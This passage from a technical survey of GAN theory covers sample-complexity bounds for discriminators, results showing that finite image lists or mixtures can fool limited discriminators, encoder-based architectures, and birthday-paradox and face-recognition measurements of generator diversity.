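with x drawn from μ and x′ from ν. They assume that φ takes values between −Δ and Δ and is L_φ-Lipschitz. This excludes the plain logarithm, which is unbounded near zero, but allows log(δ + (1 − δ)t) for a small δ > 0. The discriminator has p parameters, which form a vector of length at most 1, and moving that vector by a distance r changes any output by at most Lr.

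Under these assumptions there is a universal constant c such that, if μ̂ and ν̂ each contain at least

n ≥ c p Δ² log(L L_φ p/ε) / ε²

examples, then |d(μ̂, ν̂) − d(μ, ν)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − exp(−p). With the other quantities fixed, the requirement is of order p log(p/ε)/ε². The number of pixels does not appear except through its effect on p and L, so the exponential dependence on dimension is gone.

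The proof starts with a single discriminator, chosen before anyone looks at the data. The numbers φ(D(x₁)), …, φ(D(xₙ)) are then independent and lie between −Δ and Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that their mean differs from its expected value by more than ε/4 is at most 2 exp(−nε²/(32Δ²)). For φ(t) = t and outputs between 0 and 1, the exponent improves to −nε²/8. With 50,000 images and ε = 0.1, the bound is then about 10⁻²⁷.

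But training uses the examples to search for a discriminator that separates them from the generated ones. The averages must therefore be accurate for all of the infinitely many possible discriminators at once.

A finite net deals with this. The net is a grid over the parameter space, fine enough that every parameter vector lies within r = ε/(8LL_φ) of a grid point. A spacing of 2r/√p is fine enough, because half the diagonal of a grid cell is then r. Each axis needs roughly √p/r grid points, so the grid has about (√p/r)^p points. This number is enormous, but its logarithm is only p log(8√p·LL_φ/ε).

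Next comes the union bound: the probability that at least one grid discriminator has an inaccurate average is no more than the sum of the individual probabilities, or about

2 · (√p/r)^p · exp(−nε²/(32Δ²)).

The number of grid points grows exponentially in p, and the probability of failure at each point falls exponentially in n. Their product therefore drops below exp(−p) once n exceeds a constant times pΔ² log(LL_φp/ε)/ε², which is the condition in the theorem.

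The last step extends the result from the grid to all discriminators. Any parameter vector v has a grid point v′ within r of it. Replacing v by v′ changes φ(D(x)) by at most L_φLr = ε/8 at every x, so it changes the averages over μ and μ̂ by at most ε/8 each. These two averages differ by at most ε/4 at v′, so they differ by at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2 at v. The same argument gives a bound of ε/2 for ν and ν̂. Replacing μ and ν by μ̂ and ν̂ therefore changes the sum of the two averages by at most ε for every discriminator, so the maximum of that sum over discriminators also changes by at most ε.

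The first step assumes that the training examples are independent, which is doubtful for data such as successive measurements of a physical system. But Kühl and Gottschalk prove that the generalisation errors still shrink like n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, when the training data come from a suitable dynamical system.

### Why the size of the generator drops out

The half of the proof about real images never mentions the generator. For an integral probability metric, one line shows why:

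|d(μ, ν) − d(μ̂, ν)| ≤ d(μ, μ̂) for every ν.

This is the triangle inequality, and ν does not appear on the right-hand side. So once there are enough images to make d(μ, μ̂) small, the training score is accurate for all generators at once, including networks with a thousand times more parameters than the discriminator.

Zhang and colleagues used the same idea to bound a quantity of more direct interest, the distance between the target and the generator that training produces. Let ν_n be that generator, let ν⋆ be the best one in its class, and let η be the optimisation error. Then

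d(μ, ν_n) ≤ d(μ, μ̂) + d(μ̂, ν_n) ≤ d(μ, μ̂) + d(μ̂, ν⋆) + η ≤ d(μ, ν⋆) + 2d(μ, μ̂) + η.

Enlarging the generator class can reduce the first term of the result and leaves the second unchanged. This is odd by the standards of supervised learning, where a larger class of models usually needs more data. But GAN training evaluates the discriminators on real images, so they are the functions that can overfit to those images in this sense.

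The inequality also explains why training can safely reuse the same images. The guarantee for real images covers every discriminator at once, whatever generator it faces, so it still holds when each new generator depends on those images through earlier updates. That dependence would normally invalidate a guarantee for models fixed in advance. Only the averages over generated samples need separate treatment, and training can draw fresh noise for each generator. Arora and colleagues conclude that the theorem holds at all K steps of a training run with the same number of examples, up to a constant factor, provided that log K is at most p and much smaller than d. For a 32-by-32 colour image and a network with millions of parameters, no feasible run comes near that limit.

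The result guarantees less than it appears to, because the discriminator class also defines the distance used to measure success. If the class contained only constant functions, the distance between any two distributions would be zero, so d(μ, μ̂) would be zero and generalisation would be perfect even from a single image. Whenever d(μ, μ̂) is small, a generator that only reproduces the training set also scores well, so the same theorem implies that a limited discriminator can fail to detect a lack of diversity.

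If one measures success by the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, the generator class matters again. Zhang and colleagues bound that divergence by the neural net distance times a coefficient, which measures how hard it is to build the log-ratio of the two densities from the discriminators. A more flexible generator can make this coefficient larger. If the distributions are concentrated on thin surfaces and have no densities, the coefficient is infinite. They suggest this may explain reports that the likelihood of held-out data can get worse while the GAN loss improves.

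### When the noise is limited too

The generator's capacity also matters if training uses a fixed set of noise vectors z₁, …, zₘ. *Understanding Estimation and Generalization Error of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Ji, Zhou and Liang, 2021) analyses this case. Training can then fit both networks to those particular vectors, so the average of f(G(z)) over them has to be accurate for every combination of a discriminator f and a generator G. These compositions form a larger class of functions than the discriminators alone.

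This situation arises in practice. A GAN that turns photographs of horses into photographs of zebras takes real images as its input, and the supply of photographs is limited for both animals. Ji and colleagues mention conditional GANs and cycle-GANs, which learn such translations, as applications. They conclude that training the generator takes more samples than training the discriminator. When they trained DCGANs, an early convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 with a fixed set of m noise vectors, results improved as m grew, and m had to exceed the number of images n for good quality and diversity.

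*An error analysis of generative adversarial networks for learning distributions* (2021) bounds the noise error using the pseudo-dimension of the composed network. Pseudo-dimension measures how many points a class of functions can fit in every possible pattern. For a ReLU network with U parameters and L layers, it is at most of order U L log U, so the parameter count in the bound now includes both the generator and the discriminator. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), the noise error enters the bound twice, once for the trained generator and once for the generator it is compared with. The noise error disappears with unlimited fresh noise.

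### The theorem on a real dataset

For a discriminator with 10 million parameters, outputs between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the theorem requires p/ε² = 1 billion examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, has 1.28 million training images in its most common version, nearly 800 times fewer.

The omitted factors raise the requirement further. With the constants from the proof above, φ(t) = t and L = 1, the requirement is about 100 billion images. L could easily be much larger than 1, since it can grow exponentially with the number of layers. But it appears only inside the logarithm, so raising it a millionfold just doubles the requirement.

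The same calculation gives the largest discriminator that a dataset can support. At ε = 0.1, and still without constants, ImageNet has enough images for a discriminator with about 12,800 parameters, and CIFAR-10 has enough for one with 500. For a discriminator with 10 million parameters trained on ImageNet, the upper bound on the error is √(p/n) ≈ 2.8, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1.

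The theorem gives a number of examples that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so it doesn't show that a discriminator with 10 million parameters will overfit ImageNet. Its proof covers the worst discriminator that the architecture can express, which gradient training may never find. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that such a bound can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly. The theorem therefore explains why a finite discriminator needs only finitely many examples, but not why GANs work with the datasets people actually use.

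### Measuring capacity by weights

Counting parameters is a crude way to measure capacity. A network with millions of tiny weights may compute only very smooth functions, which have little scope for treating the training images differently from new ones. The Rademacher complexity captures this directly. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, each training image xᵢ gets a random sign τᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

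R_n(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (2/n) Σᵢ τᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

This is large if, for almost any random labelling of the images, the class contains a function that fits it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

d(μ, ν_n) ≤ d(μ, ν⋆) + 2R_n(F) + 2Δ√(2 log(1/δ)/n) + η,

where Δ is now the largest absolute value that a discriminator can output.

At one extreme, suppose F contains all continuous functions with values between −1 and 1. Then for any set of signs on distinct images, F contains a function that matches them exactly, so R_n is 2 for every n and no amount of data yields a guarantee.

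For linear discriminators f(x) = w·x, however, the complexity R_n has a bound that does not depend on the number of pixels. Suppose that w and all images have length at most 1. The best w for a given set of signs τᵢ points in the direction of Σᵢ τᵢxᵢ, so R_n is 2/n times the average length of that sum. Because the signs are random, the terms largely cancel and the average length is at most √n. Therefore R_n ≤ 2/√n. For CIFAR-10 this bound is 0.009, while the parameter-counting estimate √(p/n), with p = 3,072, is 0.25.

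The same discriminators show how large a difference a limited class can fail to detect. In the Gaussian example, the largest gap they can detect between μ and μ̂ is the length of the mean of the training points, which is about 1/√n, or 0.0045. The Wasserstein distance between replay and the target is 1.35, which is 300 times as large.

The Rademacher complexity of deep networks is harder to bound. Zhang and colleagues apply a bound that does not contain p. Its main factor is the product of the layers' spectral norms. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. They suggest that the bound's dependence on these norms may explain the success of spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm during training.

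But the bound has a second factor, which depends on how far each matrix is from a fixed reference matrix, and this factor can make the bound depend on the network's size again. Suppose a network has ten layers of 1,000 units each, its matrices all preserve length exactly, and the reference is zero. Every spectral norm is 1, the ideal case for the first factor. The second factor is 10^(3/2) × 1,000, or about 32,000, and a logarithmic term raises the total complexity to about 120,000. If the images have length at most 1, an error of 0.1 would take more than a trillion examples, even without the bound's constants. Parameter counting gives a smaller number of examples, since the network has 10 million parameters. The norm-based bound is better only if the weights are also small or close to the reference by the second factor's stricter measure.

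Could a cleverer analysis avoid the dependence on norms? Only to a degree, according to Ji and Liang (2018), in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*. They consider the problem of estimating d(μ, ν) from n samples of μ and m samples of ν, by any method at all. For ReLU discriminators and data within a distance Γ of the origin, they prove that every method has, for some pair of distributions, at least a one-in-four chance of an error of

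0.17 Γ · (M₁M₂⋯) · max(n^(−1/2), m^(−1/2))

or more. Here Mᵢ is the largest permitted Frobenius norm of layer i, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Simply computing the distance between the two samples has an error of the same order, apart from a factor that grows at least with the square root of the depth. Ji and colleagues later proved matching upper and lower bounds of this kind for the trained generator itself, so no other method of estimation could have a much better dependence on sample size and norms in the worst case.

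Such results concern the worst case within a class of networks, and the class can be far larger than the set of networks that training reaches. For example, a length-preserving layer with 1,000 units has a Frobenius norm of √1000 ≈ 32. The product of the norms of ten such layers is 10¹⁵, although the network's output is no longer than its input. For a class that permits such norms, the lower bound is correct because other networks in the class amplify their input enormously, but it gives no useful estimate of the error for this network.

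Restricting the weight norms also restricts what the discriminator can detect. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks* (2022) cites an earlier finding that ReLU networks under certain weight constraints can't represent even the absolute value function. A developer who shrinks the weights to make the training score trustworthy may therefore also reduce the range of defects the score can reflect.

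*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* instead separates the discriminator class from the class of test functions that defines the final error. In its bound, the error from sampling real images is the smaller of two fluctuations, one measured over the discriminators and the other over the test functions, so a very large discriminator need not make this term large. But if the test functions are all the 1-Lipschitz functions, the second fluctuation can be large too, as the Gaussian example shows.

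Ji and colleagues also dropped the requirement that the score be accurate for every discriminator. They studied the pair of networks that stochastic gradient training produces, and asked how much this pair changes when one sample is replaced. If the change is small, the trained discriminator's score must be similar on the training data and on the full distributions. Their bound holds even when training makes several passes over the data.

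### When a small class still determines the distribution

The results so far favour small discriminator classes. Zhang and colleagues show that a small class can still identify the target, in the sense that d(μ, ν) = 0 only if μ = ν. This holds if weighted sums of discriminators in the class, plus constants, can approximate every bounded continuous function arbitrarily closely.

If every discriminator has the same average under μ and ν, so does every weighted sum of discriminators, and therefore every function that such sums approximate. If these sums can approximate every bounded continuous function, μ and ν are identical, because the averages of all such functions determine a distribution. On a closed and bounded set of images, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

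A discriminator can be as small as a single ReLU neuron, max(w·x + b, 0), because weighted sums of such neurons are networks with one hidden layer, which can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set. The neuron's weights can even be restricted to length 1. The sampling error is also small. For images of length at most 1, the trained generator's distance from the target exceeds the best achievable by at most C/√n plus the optimisation error, where C is about 14 at 99% confidence. With n = 50,000 images, C/√n is 0.064.

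With one neuron, the distance needs few examples and is zero only when the generated distribution matches the target. However, training on a finite sample never guarantees a distance of exactly zero, and the condition does not limit how different two distributions can be when the distance between them is small.

Zhang and colleagues quantify this with the total weight needed to build a test function g from discriminators. If g is a weighted sum of discriminators and the absolute values of the weights add up to r, then the averages of g under μ and ν differ by at most r·d(μ, ν). If the sum only approximates g to within e, the bound grows by 2e. Reducing e usually requires a larger r, so the two error terms have to be balanced. A larger network can build the same g with less total weight, which gives a reason to use large discriminators even though one neuron already satisfies the condition.

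For the single neuron, the exchange rate is terrible. Zhang and colleagues compare it with the bounded Lipschitz distance, whose test functions are 1-Lipschitz and have values between −1 and 1, and which behaves much like the Wasserstein distance on a bounded set. Up to constants and logarithms, their bound is

bounded Lipschitz distance ≤ d(μ, ν)^(2/(d+3)),

where d in the exponent is the number of coordinates. For d = 3,072, the exponent is 0.00065. To guarantee a bounded Lipschitz distance of 0.1, the neuron's distance would have to be around 10⁻¹⁵³⁸, and since it shrinks like 1/√n, this would take about 10³⁰⁷⁵ images. Training directly on the bounded Lipschitz distance has a similar rate, n^(−1/d), so Zhang and colleagues attribute the slowness to the strength of the distance and not to the method of training.

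### Refining a finished model with a discriminator

The trade-off between detection and sampling error has reappeared outside GANs. Husain, De Bortoli and Nock (2026), in *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste*, use a discriminator to correct any trained generative model, such as a diffusion model. They train the discriminator to separate the model's samples from the data, then multiply the model's density at each point by a weight computed from the discriminator's output. With the usual classification loss, the weight is D(x)/(1 − D(x)), the odds that x is real.

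The cat-and-dog generator illustrates this. It produced cats 90% of the time when the target was 50%, and the optimal discriminator's outputs were 0.357 for the cat and 0.833 for the dog. Multiplying the generator's probabilities by the corresponding odds, 0.556 and 5, gives 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5 for cats and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for dogs, which matches the target. If the discriminator had learned from the training set with seven cats in ten pictures, the corrected generator would have produced 70% cats. Reweighting could not have corrected a generator that never produced dogs, because zero times any weight is still zero.

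The correction comes with an exact identity. Write ν for the original model, ν′ for the refined one and H for the class of discriminators. Then

d_H(μ̂, ν′) = D_H(μ̂, ν) − I(ν′, ν),

where D_H(μ̂, ν) is the best score that a discriminator in H achieves against the original model, and I(ν′, ν) is a divergence that measures how much the refinement changed it. In the two-image case, with the true target in place of μ̂, both terms on the right are 0.203, twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence calculated earlier, and the distance after refinement is zero.

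Husain and colleagues add the Rademacher complexity of H and a term of order 1/√n to pass from the training data to the target distribution. A richer class detects more of the model's errors, so I(ν′, ν) is larger and the refined model fits the data better, but the Rademacher term is also larger. They therefore recommend regularised discriminators over the most expressive ones available.

Their guarantee has limits that the GAN theorems share. It bounds only the distance that H defines, so it does not show that the refined model is close to the target in Wasserstein distance. The identity also requires H to be convex, which a class of networks with a fixed architecture generally is not, since the average of two such networks is usually a larger network. For diffusion models, applying the correction at each noise level does not by itself produce samples from ν′, but Husain and colleagues point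 to other techniques that can fix this. They ran no experiments, but their framework includes an earlier method of guiding diffusion models with a discriminator, which had already improved results in practice.

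## What a discriminator of limited size cannot detect

A small or strongly regularised discriminator gives a score that can be estimated well from a finite training set, but it also misses more differences between the generated and target distributions. Arora and colleagues measured how much it can miss using the generator's support size, the number of distinct images the generator can produce. They proved that a generator choosing from a fixed list of images can pass for the whole target distribution. The required length of the list depends on the discriminator, not on the target.

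### A list that passes for the target

Draw N images independently from μ, and let ν be the generator that picks one of them at random, like the fresh list among the five imagined generators. The list is a sample from μ, so the grid argument for training images applies to it too. Once N exceeds a constant times pΔ² log(LL_φp/ε)/ε², the average of φ(1 − D) over the list is within ε/2 of its average over μ, for every discriminator D with p parameters. Therefore

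E[φ(D(x))] + E[φ(1 − D(x′))] − 2φ(½) ≤ E[φ(D(x)) + φ(1 − D(x))] − 2φ(½) + ε/2,

where x comes from μ and x′ from the list. Arora and colleagues take φ to be concave, so φ(t) + φ(1 − t) is never more than 2φ(½). The right-hand side is then at most ε/2, and no discriminator of this size can separate the list from the target by more than ε.

Suppose the discriminator has 1 million parameters and outputs between 0 and 1, with φ(t) = t, L = 1 and ε = 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the list needs p/ε² = 100 million images. The grid argument with its constants gives 2p log(4√p/ε)/ε², or about 2.1 billion. Such a discriminator would then sort an even mixture of real and generated images correctly at most 55% of the time. Two billion images is far fewer than the 10⁵⁰ that Gulrajani and colleagues thought plausible for natural images. A kind of image that makes up a ten-billionth of the target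 would be missing from about four in five such lists.

More training data for the discriminator does not help. The argument uses exact averages over μ, which is equivalent to training on unlimited real images, and the 55% limit still holds. With another billion photographs, a developer could find the best discriminator of this size more reliably, but that discriminator would be no better at distinguishing the list from μ. It would have to recognise the list's members, and 1 million parameters can't store two billion arbitrary images. Arora and colleagues mention similar earlier results in pseudorandomness, the study of small sets that look random to every test of limited complexity.

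The corollary gives a sufficient length, but much shorter lists are enough against some discriminators. For the linear discriminators discussed earlier, the detectable gap shrinks like 1/√N, so some list of 100 images is enough for ε = 0.1, however many pixels the images have.

### Why winning is no evidence of learning

A generator wins the game if the discriminator can do little better than guess. Generators often win in practice, and Arora and colleagues asked whether this was because so many real distributions just happen to lie close to something a compact network can produce. They concluded that a large enough generator can win whatever the target distribution is.

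The result concerns approximate equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching. An equilibrium may not exist if each player must choose a single network, just as no single move is safe in rock-paper-scissors. Arora and colleagues therefore first let the generator be a mixture, which picks one of several networks at random for each sample.

They assume that for every image x, some setting of the generator's weights makes its output almost always close to x. An infinite mixture of generators can then imitate any target distribution μ by drawing x from μ and running a generator whose output is within a small distance ζ of x on average. The mixture's Wasserstein distance from μ is at most ζ, so a discriminator that is L′-Lipschitz in the image gains at most an amount of order L_φL′ζ, which can be made arbitrarily small.

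A finite mixture comes from drawing T networks at random from the infinite one. The concentration bound, the grid and the union bound work as before, with networks in place of images. If

T = CΔ² p log(LL′L_φp/ε)/ε²

for a suitable constant C, some mixture of T networks wins to within ε against every discriminator with p parameters. The discriminator's strategy in this equilibrium is to output ½ for everything.

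The theorem makes no assumption about μ. The same number of generators is enough for faces, bedrooms or static, so fooling this discriminator does not show that the generator has learned anything beyond what the discriminator can detect. In the extreme case, each network in the mixture ignores its noise and always produces its own fixed image, so the mixture is again a finite list of images.

### Folding the mixture into one network

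A single network with one extra layer can imitate the mixture. It feeds its noise z to all T component networks and uses one additional Gaussian number, h, to select one component's output.

First, cut the real line at points z₁ < … < z_{T−1} into T intervals that h hits with equal probability. Two ReLU units can build a steep step at each cut:

fᵢ(h) = max((h − zᵢ)/δ + ½, 0) − max((h − zᵢ)/δ − ½, 0).

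The function fᵢ is 0 to the left of the i-th cut and 1 to the right, and rises in a straight line over a narrow width δ. With f₀ = 1 and f_T = 0, the difference sᵢ = fᵢ₋₁ − fᵢ is 1 when h lies in interval i and 0 when it lies in another, except near the cuts. For four components, the cuts are at −0.674, 0 and 0.674. If h = 0.3, then f₁, f₂ and f₃ are 1, 1 and 0, so s₁ to s₄ are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the network should output the third component's image.

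To apply the switches, the network subtracts B(1 − sᵢ) inside every final ReLU of component i, where B is larger than any value the component can produce. If sᵢ is 1, the subtraction changes nothing. If sᵢ is 0, the input to the ReLU is negative, so the output is 0. The sum of all T outputs is therefore the selected image. The construction can fail only when h falls on one of the ramps, and a small enough δ makes this as rare as necessary.

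The resulting network has about T times p parameters, which is of order p² log(p/ε)/ε². For the discriminator with 1 million parameters and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁴ parameters even without constants and logarithms. Storing a plain list of images takes less space, but 100 million colour images of 64 by 64 pixels still require 1.2 trillion numbers. A generator of ordinary size can't hold an arbitrary list that long. The theorem therefore does not rule out better guarantees when the generator comes from a restricted family and the discriminator is matched to it.

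Arora and colleagues also trained small mixtures, which they called MIX+GAN. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five DCGANs reached an Inception Score of 7.72, against 7.16 for one DCGAN and 7.34 for a single DCGAN five times as large.

### Adding an encoder

Mode collapse is a generator's failure to produce whole regions of the target distribution. Some researchers hoped to prevent it with an encoder, a network E that takes an image x and estimates which noise vector z could have produced it. BiGAN and Adversarially Learned Inference (ALI) give the discriminator pairs instead of single images. A real pair is (x, E(x)), and a generated pair is (G(z), z), where G is the generator. If the generator mapped many noise vectors to one image, the encoder could not determine which of them had produced it, and the resulting mismatch between real and generated pairs should reveal the collapse.

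Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, proved that the objective does not guarantee this. Their target consists of images in which Gaussian noise replaces a few evenly spaced values. With 100 noise coordinates and a 64 by 64 colour image, noise would replace every 122nd of the 12,288 values, which a viewer would hardly notice.

The encoder only copies out the image's noisy values, using one weight per coordinate, so the code carries no information about what the image shows. The generator divides the space of noise vectors into m equally probable blocks and stores one image for each. Given z, it looks up the image for z's block and writes z into the noisy positions. The code therefore matches the noise in the image whether the pair comes from the encoder or the generator. The pairs differ only in that the generated images come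 from a list of m, and no discriminator with p parameters can use this to tell them apart by more than ε if m is about pΔ² log²(pΔLL_φ/ε)/ε².

The earlier argument about lists didn't cover this case because it had no encoder. A fair comparison requires an encoder smaller than the discriminator, and nobody knows how to write down a small network that inverts a realistic image generator. An encoder that only extracts noise doesn't have to invert the generator, but using one requires the assumption about noisy images. Arora, Risteski and Zhang expect the proof to extend to unaltered images if a small network can extract some randomness from them, but they preferred not to rely on that.

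*Do GANs learn the distribution?* (2018), by the same three researchers, Arora, Risteski and Zhang, combines this theorem with an experimental test of support size from 2017.

### The birthday paradox test

Nobody can look through a generator's entire output to count its distinct images. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated the number from how soon the generator repeats itself. If a generator picks from N equally likely images, the probability that s samples contain no repeat is

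(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) ⋯ (1 − (s − 1)/N) ≈ exp(−s²/(2N)).

The probability that s samples drawn from N equally likely items are all different falls to one half when s is about 1.18√N. For N = 365 that is between 22 and 23, which is why a group of 23 people has about an even chance of a shared birthday. If batches of s samples contain a repeat about half the time, N is roughly s².

A GAN's output varies continuously, so exact repeats practically never occur. Arora and Zhang therefore looked for near-duplicates. They drew a batch of images, found the 20 most similar pairs automatically, and checked by eye whether a person would call any pair the same image. They then repeated this with new batches. For CelebA they measured similarity by the distance between pixel values, which works because the faces are centred and aligned. For CIFAR-10 they compared features from a trained image classifier.

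| Model | Training data | Batch size for at least an even chance of a duplicate | Implied support |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | CelebA, about 200,000 faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN, three components | CelebA | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI | CelebA | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN: aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images per class | 500 | 250,000 |
| Stacked GAN: dogs | CIFAR-10 | 300 | 90,000 |
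| Stacked GAN: horses | CIFAR-10 | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN: cats, trucks | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN: automobiles, frogs | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 2,500 |

The implied support of s² is a deliberately rough estimate. Solving the formula for a probability of one half gives about 115,000 for DCGAN. With batches of 640, the chance of a duplicate rose to 90%, which gives about 89,000, so the two estimates agree reasonably well. These figures are all for models from 2017 or earlier.

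DCGAN's estimated support is smaller than its training set, but it had not simply memorised that set. Arora and Zhang found that the training images nearest to the generated duplicates were clearly different from them. The failure resembles drawing from a limited list of new images more than repeating training images. ALI's output was more diverse than DCGAN's with a discriminator of roughly the same size, so the encoder may help in practice even though its objective doesn't guarantee diversity. Combining three DCGANs brought no visible gain in diversity.

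The test depends on sharp images. Variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model, produced faces too blurry to tell whether two were the same. A DCGAN trained on bedrooms produced the same corrupted noise pattern in 43 of 900 samples. Pairs of these samples filled the top of the list of similar pairs, while the closest uncorrupted pairs did not look alike.

### Uneven probabilities and the meaning of "duplicate"

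*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that the birthday calculation assumes equally likely images. Suppose a generator produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise draws from billions. A batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing that image at least twice, so the test would suggest a support of a few hundred. Arora and Zhang accept this, but reply that concentrating on a few images in this way would itself be a failure of training. This happened on CIFAR-10, where the generator repeatedly produced one particular car.

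Their reply holds if the target has no such concentration itself. But the test estimates the inverse of the probability that two random samples match, which equals the number of possible outputs only if all outputs are equally likely. A low result shows that the generator often repeats itself. It doesn't show how many rare images the generator can also produce.

Deciding what counts as a duplicate is harder. Visual inspection removes the similarity measure's false alarms, and a better measure could only find more duplicates, so Arora and Zhang treat their figures as upper bounds. But the bounds hold only for one standard of sameness. CelebA contains about 11,000 people, so a random batch of 400 real photographs would include around seven pairs showing the same person. If such pairs counted as duplicates, the training set itself would contain plenty. Arora and Zhang based their benchmark for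 real faces on everyday experience, in which most people know thousands of others but the only doubles among them are twins.

### Later measurements of diversity

Later researchers replaced the human judge with face-recognition networks. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used one to look for similar pairs and found duplicates in more than half of batches of 250 faces. That implies a support of about 60,000 faces. This is smaller than DCGAN's support, but it is three times the size of the model's training set, which was also much smaller than DCGAN's.

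Marriott, Madiouni and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of GANs for Identity-related Applications*, added the missing comparison with real faces. They tested the official versions of ProGAN and StyleGAN, which generate high-resolution faces and were trained on the 30,000 images of CelebA-HQ. They set the matching threshold so that one in 10,000 pairs of real images of different people counted as a match. At that threshold, about 12 in 10,000 pairs of ProGAN faces and 16 in 10,000 pairs of StyleGAN faces matched. Pairs of one generated and one training face matched slightly less often than the real pairs did. The generators were therefore producing new faces, but these resembled one another more often than the faces of different real people do.

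The inverse of the matching rate is an effective number of identities, the same quantity that the birthday test estimates. It is 10,000 for the real faces and 1,220 for the most varied version of StyleGAN, which is 12% as many. A looser threshold raises that share to 22%, so even the comparison with real data depends somewhat on the threshold. Marriott and colleagues also warn that mislabelled photographs in CelebA-HQ inflate the matching rate for real pairs, which would make the generators look better than they are.

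In *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023) calculated an upper bound on the number of distinct people StyleGAN3 can generate, and found that it depends strongly on the matcher's threshold. The bound is 1.43 million if the threshold lets the matcher mistake different people for the same person 0.1% of the time, 17,960 at 1%, and 562 at 10%. ProGAN, StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model gave similar results. The method compares the size of the region that all generated faces span with the size of the region one person occupies. It doesn't measure how often generated faces fall in each part of the larger region, so a generator can score well and still repeat a few faces far too often.

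On varied photographs, newer GANs cover more of the target distribution than older ones. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists recall on ImageNet, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones, as 0.28 for BigGAN-deep, 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL and 0.57 to 0.59 for two multi-step diffusion and flow models. But these scores can overstate a generator's coverage, because a few generated images can make many real ones count as covered (*CADMA*, 2026).

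### Whether training finds these generators

The theorems show that a poor generator can fool a discriminator of limited size. Arora and colleagues note that gradient training may not find an equilibrium even if one exists. Training might also avoid poor generators for reasons nobody yet understands. The birthday test shows that some trained GANs had low diversity, but it does not by itself show that the discriminator's limited capacity was the cause.

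Arora and Zhang ran what they call a crude first test of that link, using eight DCGANs that differed only in the width of the discriminator. The widest discriminator had about 64 times as many parameters as the narrowest. The estimated support grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off, perhaps because a network needs more depth as well as width to gain useful capacity.

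The trend fits the theorem better than the numbers do. With filters of the usual size, a mid-sized discriminator in this series has roughly 3 million parameters. For ε = 0.1, p/ε² is then 300 million, almost 2,000 times the measured support of 160,000. This is consistent with the corollary, which gives a sufficient length and doesn't rule out much shorter lists. But the corollary therefore can't explain why DCGAN's diversity was so low.

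Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, looked for other causes in newer models. They sampled a million faces from StyleGAN and searched for where the faces clustered most densely. The 80 nearest neighbours of the face they found there were almost identical to it, while those of a randomly chosen face varied widely. The clustering persisted when they balanced the training data by identity, race and gender, repeated training ten times, stopped it earlier or later, or changed the resolution and architecture. They did not identify the cause, and they did not vary the discriminator's capacity on its own.

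They did find less crowding with PacGAN, a method that shows the discriminator several samples at once. With packs of four, the average crowding score fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Seeing a pack lets the discriminator compare images, which gives it a direct way to notice repetition that it lacks when it sees one image at a time. But repeats alone would expose only severe collapse, because if a generator produced 160,000 equally likely images, only about one pack of four in 27,000 would contain a repeat.

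Diffusion models are trained without a discriminator and also produce images with low diversity, so limited discriminators can't be the whole explanation. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) compared generated images with test images using the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct images computed from their pairwise similarities. On ImageNet and other standard collections, the test images consistently scored substantially higher. Farnia and colleagues also proved that the expected logarithm of the score rises with the number of samples. A finite training set therefore tends to look less diverse than the target distribution, and a model that closely fits the training set can have the same shortfall, however it was trained.

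## Whether fooling a discriminator can guarantee Wasserstein closeness

Discriminators strong enough to guarantee Wasserstein closeness can need exponentially many images to give an accurate score, while a fixed list of images can fool discriminators small enough to score accurately with fewer.

But a restricted family of generators might be unable to store such a list, so small discriminators might be reliable against that family. Two groups studied this possibility and reached opposite answers because they considered different families.

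### Discriminators matched to a generator family

Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, gave the positive answer. Let 𝒢 be the set of distributions that the generator can produce, and assume that the target μ is one of them. A class F of discriminators has restricted approximability for 𝒢 if, for all μ and ν in 𝒢,

c₁ W(μ, ν)^α ≤ d_F(μ, ν) ≤ c₂ W(μ, ν),

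where α is between 1 and 2, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that may depend on the dimension. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of W.) The neural net distance d_F then has to track the Wasserstein distance only between members of 𝒢, and can be completely wrong about everything else.

The lower bound on d_F rules out mode collapse when d_F is low enough. Suppose the target has ten equally likely modes, 10 apart, and the generator misses one of them. A tenth of the mass then has to move a distance of about 10, so W is about 1 and d_F can't be below about c₁. The upper bound means that when d_F is high, the generator's distribution really is far from the target in Wasserstein distance. This bound holds if all the discriminators are c₂-Lipschitz.

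Replay still has a small neural net distance from the target, but it isn't a counterexample here because 𝒢 doesn't contain it. Training measures the distance between μ̂ and ν, which is close to the distance between μ and ν if the discriminators have limited capacity. Since μ and ν both belong to 𝒢, the inequality bounds W(μ, ν) in terms of their neural net distance.

### Recovering a Gaussian with one neuron

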